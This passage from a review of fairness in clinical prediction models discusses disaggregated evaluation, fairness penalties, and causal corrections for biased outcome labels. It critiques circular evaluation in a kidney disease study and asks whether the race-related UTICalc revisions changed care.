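Even with accurate labels, a model can perform differently in two groups without treating either unfairly. Suppose the risk of death is 40% for severe cases and 10% for mild ones in both groups, and everybody gets the same care. Half of one group and a fifth of the other are severely ill. A rule that flags severe cases will catch 80% of the deaths in the sicker group and 50% in the healthier one. It will also flag 40% of the survivors in the sicker group and 14% in the healthier one. Every patient's predicted risk is correct, and patients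 who are equally ill get the same decision.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examines the best possible model under several causal graphs, each with a different reason for groups to differ. The best model did not guarantee equal average performance under any of these graphs. A model that predicts as well as possible for each group is calibrated in every group, but its error rates generally differ between groups.

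Their remedy is to reweight the whole population so that its features match those of one group, then compare the model's performance in the two. In the example, the model's sensitivity in the whole population would fall to 50% if that population had the healthier group's mix of patients, so the mix explains the entire gap. However, a bad model can pass this check. If group membership adds no information about the outcome beyond the features, a model that ignores it makes the same errors for similar patients in every group, however large those errors are.

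The researchers tested their approach on simulated data and an American census survey. Differences in features explained more of the gap between racial groups in predicting income than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance. The researchers used no clinical records, and they assumed that the labels were unbiased and the data representative. Unequal care violates the assumption about labels. A developer who finds a performance gap in hospital data therefore cannot tell from the gap alone whether it comes from the patients, the model or the recorded outcome.

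### What fairness penalties did to accuracy

Before causal corrections became common, researchers mostly tried to equalise predictions across groups directly. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) tested this approach on 25 combinations of database, outcome and protected attribute, using Stanford hospital records, American insurance claims and MIMIC-III. For each combination, they trained models with six kinds of penalty for unequal predictions, at ten strengths.

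The penalties usually reduced the inequality they targeted, but they made predictions worse within almost every group. One strong penalty, meant to equalise predictions for men and women who returned to hospital, slightly increased the difference. Without a penalty, the Stanford model for readmission within 30 days had an AUROC of 0.71 for white patients and 0.66 for Black patients, although its average calibration error was below one percentage point in every racial group. All these scores are based on recorded outcomes, so they show how much the penalties reduced accuracy but not whether patients in equal need got more equal predictions. Pfohl and colleagues concluded that such methods do not account for causes, which is necessary for reasoning about how disparities arise.

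*Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* (Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An, 2026) found similar conflicts without using a penalty. The study predicted readmission within 30 days for patients with diabetes in American hospitals. Its revised model gave more weight to underrepresented racial groups and included features that recorded which data were missing. Neither change is a causal correction. The revised model was tested on 20,203 hospital stays.

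| Measure | Ordinary model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between racial groups in the share flagged | 20.6 points | 12.4 points |
| Lowest group sensitivity divided by highest | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.648 | 0.640 |
| Brier score (mean squared error of the probabilities) | 0.231 | 0.213 |

Selection rates became more equal across groups, but sensitivity became less equal. This could happen if the revised model flagged fewer patients in every group, because smaller percentages can differ by fewer percentage points but by a larger ratio. The two models' confidence intervals overlap for both fairness measures, so neither change is certain. In a second test on synthetic insurance claims, the gap in selection rates grew from 69 to 73 percentage points.

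The Brier score improved but was still poor. About 11% of the patients returned to hospital, so giving everyone an 11% risk would score about 0.10, less than half the error of either model. The revised model's probabilities were also poorly calibrated within racial groups. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An describe the result as a trade-off between fairness, calibration and discrimination, and say it does not show that the model is ready for clinical use.

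### How researchers tested the causal corrections

The causal corrections described earlier target more relevant quantities than these penalties do, but testing them requires outcomes that unequal care has not distorted. The table compares what researchers used for these tests.

| Correction | Test with simulated or altered data | Outcome used with real records |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual risk, child welfare | Simulated people with both outcomes known | Estimated outcomes without investigation, and later removal from home |
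| Marginal structural model, statins | Simulated patients with known untreated risk | None known to be true; comparison with a model that ignored later statins |
| Counterfactual fairness, Stanford | Patient records regenerated with a different race | Recorded deaths and long stays |
| Path-specific penalties and resampling | Simulated data with known effects, to test the estimates | Recorded diagnoses |
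| DCEM, sepsis | Simulated patients with known illness | Recorded diagnoses, after the researchers hid some from the training data |
| PriMeD and FLMD | A known confounder withheld from FLMD | Recorded deaths, procedures, long stays and readmissions |
| Hidden Markov model, kidney disease | Simulated patients with known diagnoses under equal testing | Diagnoses partly imputed by the method itself |

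Researchers know the true answer in a simulation, but they usually build the simulation from the causal graph that the method assumes, so it cannot test whether that graph describes a real hospital. It can show that the mathematics works and, if the researchers also break some assumptions, how badly the method fails.

Recorded outcomes come from real patients but contain the bias that the method is meant to remove. A successful correction may therefore lower a model's score against these outcomes, and an ineffective one may leave it unchanged. The small changes in AUROC that researchers reported for several of these methods are weak evidence of whether the methods worked.

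The albumin study had a better standard, the results of randomised trials, but only for the average effect of treatment.

#### The circular test in the kidney study

Imputed outcomes create a different problem when they are used for both training and evaluation. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* trained the corrected prediction model on the diagnoses that the hidden Markov model had reconstructed, then scored all three models against those same diagnoses.

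The corrected model was almost certain to pass this test, because logistic regression makes the predicted and observed totals match in every group that has its own yes/no term in the model. This model had such terms for diabetes, hypertension, cardiovascular disease, sex, ethnicity and deprivation. Its ratios near 1 show that it fit the labels it was trained on. Suppose a faulty method added 55 diagnoses at random for every 100 recorded ones. A model trained on the enlarged set would have a ratio of 1, while the ordinary model would have a ratio of 1.55 and would look even worse if the method added more.

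The ordinary model's overall ratio of 1.51 mainly reflects how many diagnoses the method added, roughly 1,800 on top of the 3,524 in the records. The researchers also repeated the analysis on resampled data, which corrects for overfitting but not for errors in how the method reconstructed diagnoses. They report that the corrected model would lead to better decisions at a range of risk thresholds, but they calculated this using the same reconstructed diagnoses.

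Two other pieces of evidence are not circular. In the simulations, the researchers knew the true outcomes, and the correction worked well when its assumptions held. The method also estimated that doctors had diagnosed about half of kidney disease cases, which agrees with earlier British research. This agreement supports the method's estimate of how many cases were missed, but not its estimate of which people had them. To check who had the missed cases, researchers would need to test a random sample of undiagnosed people.

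#### Who gained from the correction

Even if the reconstruction is right, the largest gains went to people without hypertension and people without diabetes, neither of which is a protected group. The ordinary model's ratio was highest for the first group, at 1.57, and almost as high for the second. The correction brought both to 1.01. Doctors had tested these people less because they seemed to be at lower risk.

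The ordinary model had underestimated risk about equally for men and women. It had underestimated risk less for non-White participants than for White participants, and less for people in the most deprived fifth than for others (1.45 against 1.53). The correction therefore raised predictions proportionally more for White and less deprived people. That may be medically appropriate, since a missed case matters whoever has it, but it did not shift predictions in favour of disadvantaged groups.

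### A fairer score and fairer care

A fairer score helps patients only if it changes a decision and that decision improves their health. Anderson and colleagues tried to trace both steps for UTICalc, a calculator in clinical use for urinary tract infection in young children. Its developers have revised it because of concerns about race. The 2020 version kept race but added an alert when race alone had changed the recommendation to taking a urine sample. The 2022 version replaced race with history of urinary infection and duration of fever. UTICalc is a useful example of the gap between changing a score and changing care, although these revisions are not causal corrections.

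In a test set of 292 children, the gap in sensitivity between Black and non-Black children fell from 44 points in the first version to 14 in the 2022 version. The recommendations changed considerably:

| Recommendation for a catheter sample | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from no to yes | 27 | 8 |
| Changed from yes to no | 7 | 35 |
| Unchanged | 78 | 137 |

The researchers then used a decision tree to estimate how the children would fare. The tree covers the urine sample, the laboratory result, antibiotics and possible antibiotic resistance, and it assigns each outcome a value between 0 and 1. The average value was 0.950 with both versions. The gap between the racial groups fell from 0.015 to 0.007, but the change was not statistically significant. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the fairer predictions did not reduce inequality in outcomes.

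The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. The test set was small, and the gap in estimated outcomes fell by about half. The tree also measures outcomes by medical bills, so it counts a missed infection as little more than the cost of a return visit and antibiotics. It leaves out the pain of a catheter and any lasting kidney damage.

The tree also calculates a child's expected outcome from the calculator's own probabilities, so as in the kidney study, the model being tested helped produce the results used to judge it. By this measure, Black children already fared slightly better than others under the first version. But if that version underestimated their risk, it would also have overestimated how well they would do.

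The comparison also assumes that doctors and parents follow the tree's decisions. In practice, doctors may ignore a recommendation, and may do so more often for some families than for others. Fairer care would mean that children with the same risk of infection were equally likely to be tested and treated. To measure that, researchers would have to observe what doctors did.

The studies in the table of causal corrections used past records or simulated data. None gave doctors a corrected model and followed what happened to their patients, so the studies provide no direct evidence that these corrections made care more equal.

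A trial could randomly assign hospitals to an ordinary or a corrected model and compare testing, treatment and health in each patient group. Researchers would need to examine a random sample of patients from every group in the same way, whichever model the hospital used, because routine diagnoses depend partly on who gets tested. If a corrected model led doctors to test more people in an undertested group, recorded illness would rise there even as patients got better care.
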